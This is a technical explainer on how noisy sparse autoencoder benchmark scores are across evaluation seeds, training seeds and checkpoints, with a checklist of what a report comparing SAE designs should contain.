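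The single-run result on RAVEL is fragile because a threshold based on the 16,000-latent SAE's standard deviation of 0.003 would be 0.012, which is more than the gap of 0.010. The result on automated interpretability has a different weakness because it is one of five comparisons. When two SAEs are equal, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so five independent comparisons have a 23% chance of at least one. Testing each at the 1% level brings the total back to about 5%. This raises the single-run multiplier from 3.93 to 6.5 and the threshold for automated interpretability to 0.026, so the gap on that metric is no longer significant. With five runs of each SAE, all four gaps remain significant.

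**Whether the comparison is fair.** Both SAEs are the "canonical" ones for their width. Google's download page for them, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, defines the canonical SAE as the one with an average L0 closest to 100. At a width of 65,000, Google released SAEs for this layer with an L0 of 21, 38, 72, 141 and 297, so the canonical one has an L0 of 72, which Neuronpedia confirms. For the 16,000-latent SAE, Neuronpedia gives an L0 of 82, and SAEBench measured 80.

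The audit, however, gives the 16,000-latent SAE an L0 of 124.7. Chanin's scores for this SAE closely match the public SAEBench results (0.756 against 0.760 on sparse probing at $k$ = 1), so he probably evaluated the same SAE but measured L0 differently. He may have included the beginning-of-text token, which SAEBench leaves out. In texts of 128 tokens, about 5,700 active latents at that token would raise the average from 80 to 125. The labels of 82 and 72 are the better basis for comparison because both come from Google.

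By those labels, the SAEs are fairly well matched in sparsity. Automated interpretability scores tend to be better at low L0, so the larger SAE's lower L0 may explain part of its lead there. RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0, so the larger SAE leads on RAVEL despite a slight disadvantage from its lower L0.

A threshold based on reseeding can't show whether a lead extends to other concepts, because reseeding changes the random choices within a test but not its datasets. In sparse probing, the smaller SAE's lead of 0.034 is repeatable on the five original datasets but absent across the 113 datasets of sae-probes, even though both results are precise. The sae-probes result is better evidence for a general claim.

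The warning is even clearer for SCR, where the smaller SAE scores higher at $N$ = 10 and the larger one scores higher at $N$ = 500. At $N$ = 500, the larger SAE leads by 0.351 to 0.302, and with five runs of each SAE this gap narrowly passes its threshold of 0.044. The gaps at both values of $N$ are statistically significant, so more runs can't resolve the contradiction.

### Checkpoint noise

Chanin measured checkpoint noise using the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs from his training experiment. For each score, he fitted a smooth curve to each SAE's values over training and measured how far individual checkpoints deviated from it. His signal-to-noise ratio is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores divided by this noise.

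The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error and explained variance, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing at $k$ = 1, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR's ratio was 3.5 to 3.9 at $N$ = 20 and below, higher than RAVEL's, even though a perfect synthetic dictionary had scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at $N$ = 10. TPP's ratio was 1.1 to 1.6 at $N$ = 10.

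If two SAEs differ by one standard deviation of the spread between SAEs, and the jitter is normally distributed, one checkpoint of each gives the right order with probability $\Phi(\mathrm{ratio}/\sqrt{2})$, which is 76% at a ratio of 1 and 92% at a ratio of 2. Chanin calls picking a winner from one checkpoint roughly a coin flip when the ratio is 2 or less, which is too pessimistic for many pairs. Closer pairs will be much harder to order, and so will four SAEs at once.

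The ratio is also too favorable in one respect. Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once, so any effect of the training seed counts as a real difference between them.

An evaluator should decide which checkpoint to use before seeing the scores. The best of five equally good checkpoints will score about 1.2 standard deviations above their average by luck, so a researcher who picks the best checkpoint of a new design and the last checkpoint of the baseline gives the new design an unfair advantage. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints for each design avoids this.

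### Training the same design again

A claim that one design is better than another has to hold when both SAEs are trained again with different random seeds. The Gemma Scope SAEs can't be used to check this. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the same seed for every SAE in the collection.

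Chanin therefore trained his own. His four variants are Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents, 100 of them active per token. At each training step, the loss includes the full dictionary and $n$ smaller nested sizes drawn at random, with $n$ from 1 to 4. The variants differ only in $n$, so this is the kind of small design choice that researchers often want a benchmark to settle. He trained each variant from three seeds on 300 million tokens and divided the variation in every score into three parts:

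- $V_{\mathrm{variant}}$: the variance between the averages of the four variants
- $V_{\mathrm{seed}}$: the variance between training runs of the same variant
- $V_{\mathrm{snap}}$: the variance between checkpoints of the same run

The variant share is $V_{\mathrm{variant}}$ divided by the sum of all three variances. Suppose the variants' average scores are 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, which have a variance of 0.00017. If the standard deviation is 0.01 across runs of the same variant and 0.02 across checkpoints, the other two variances are 0.00010 and 0.00040. The variant share is then 0.00017 / 0.00067, or about 25%.

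The table shows some of the results. The last column counts how many variants came first on at least one of the three seeds.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint | Different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that are not dead | 78% | 0% | 22% | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% | 1 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% | 1 |
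| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% | 2 |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% | 2 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% | 3 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% | 3 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% | 3 |

Chanin counts a variant share above 20% as clear evidence of a difference, because noise alone produced a share that high in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations. Only seven of the 34 scores passed this threshold: the first five in the table, explained variance, and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions. The seven are not all independent, because mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity all measure reconstruction.

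RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. Chanin's simulation used independent noise at every checkpoint, but a training seed can shift all checkpoints of a run together. An average over three seeds still contains a third of the seed variance, so chance alone would give RAVEL a variant share of about 9% (26% / 3). The measured share of 25% is 2.9 times as large, below the ratio of about 4.1 that a standard analysis of variance requires for this design. For sae-probes at $k$ = 1, the ratio is about 10. RAVEL also ranked the variants differently from seed to seed, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

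On nine scores, each seed had a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once could have named any of three variants the best. Chanin notes that this count is no more than chance would produce. If every winner were random, about 13 of the 34 scores would have three different winners, and about two would have the same winner every time. Another nine scores had the same winner on all three seeds, which suggests that some of those scores detect a real difference.

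Detecting a small difference between two designs takes many training runs. If the designs differ by one standard deviation of the variation between runs, a researcher needs about 17 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The advice from Karvonen and colleagues to compare designs at several L0 values helps a little, because each L0 value adds a separate training run. But when two equally good designs are compared at four L0 values, one of them will lead at all four in one case out of eight.

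### How far the scores agree

Chanin also checked whether different scores ranked the SAEs in the same order. For the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the average rank correlation between scores was +0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka variants, it was +0.08, so an SAE's rank on one score was almost no help in predicting its rank on another. Even the sparse probing scores at $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 10 had a correlation of −0.4 with each other.

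These averages leave out the noisiest scores, but each correlation still compares only four SAEs. Two random orderings of four items typically have a correlation of about 0.6, positive or negative, so the −0.4 alone means little. The +0.08 doesn't prove that the scores measure different things either, because two scores that measure the same property will still disagree if noise largely determines each ranking. A researcher who compares small variants on 34 scores will probably find some on which the new variant wins, and reporting only those would be misleading.

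### Why mean squared error is the steadiest score

Measuring mean squared error involves few random choices, because the evaluator doesn't train a probe, sample latents or ask a language model to judge anything. SAEBench averages the error over 409,600 tokens. If the standard deviation of the per-token error is about equal to its mean, chance typically moves the average by about 1/640, or 0.16%. The real figure is somewhat higher because tokens from the same text are correlated. Training also minimises this error directly, so runs from different seeds end up with nearly the same value.

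Mean squared error ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order on every seed, with the fewest nested sizes always best, but this consistency doesn't show that the metric measures the right thing. The extra sizes are there to keep general latents intact, and are expected to make reconstruction somewhat worse. Someone who chose by mean squared error would always reject them, however much they improved the latents. Similarly, on synthetic data, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered the planted features poorly.

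TPP at $N$ = 500 is also steady but misleading. It ranked the variants almost as consistently as mean squared error did, with a correlation of 0.87 between seeds, but it falls as training continues.

### Similar scores from different latents

Two training runs can reconstruct equally well with largely different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, using the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

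By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

The overlap between seeds fell with greater width and more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which may explain why earlier work was more optimistic. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that training was robust to the seed.

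Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones were also easy to describe. One of these, which a second training run would have missed, was for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the model's features.

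In a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. However, their matching test was looser, because it compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a match. The SAEs were also much smaller than the one for Llama.

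The latents that almost never reappeared also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always reappeared. To make the comparison fair, Gerasimov and colleagues therefore deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Deleting the stable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. This helps explain how reconstruction can stay so steady when a large part of the dictionary changes.

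Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs cover much the same region of activation space, though each SAE divides it differently. Some overlap is unsurprising, because the region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. They then built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench.

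A stable average score does not guarantee that a particular latent will reappear when the SAE is retrained. A claim about one latent, such as "this SAE has a latent for deception", needs its own check in a second training run.

### What a report should contain

A reader can judge a claimed improvement if the report gives the following:

1. **The SAEs:** the model, layer, width, share of dead latents and measured L0, including which tokens the L0 covers.
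2. **The scores:** the version of each test and its settings, such as $k$ or $N$, with the average and standard deviation.
3. **The runs:** the number of evaluation seeds and, separately, the number of training seeds. Five evaluations of one SAE are not five training runs.
4. **The checkpoint:** the rule for choosing it, applied equally to both designs.
5. **The threshold:** the gap that would count as real, calculated from these SAEs' own standard deviations.
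6. **All comparisons:** every score the researcher looked at, including those that showed no difference or favoured the baseline.
7. **Individual latents:** for any latent the report interprets, whether a close match appears in a second training run.

When computing time is limited, extra training runs are usually more useful than extra evaluations of the same SAE. Evaluating each new run once, with a new evaluation seed, captures noise from both training and evaluation. In the audit, training one Matryoshka variant took about three hours on an H100 GPU, and a full round of evaluations took about two. Training and evaluating three runs of each of two designs would therefore take about 30 hours.

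The number of training runs also limits what a researcher can claim. Five evaluations of each of the two Gemma Scope SAEs support the claim that the 65,000-latent SAE scores 0.010 higher on RAVEL than the 16,000-latent one, which is enough for choosing between them. A claim that wider SAEs do better on RAVEL would need several training runs at each width.
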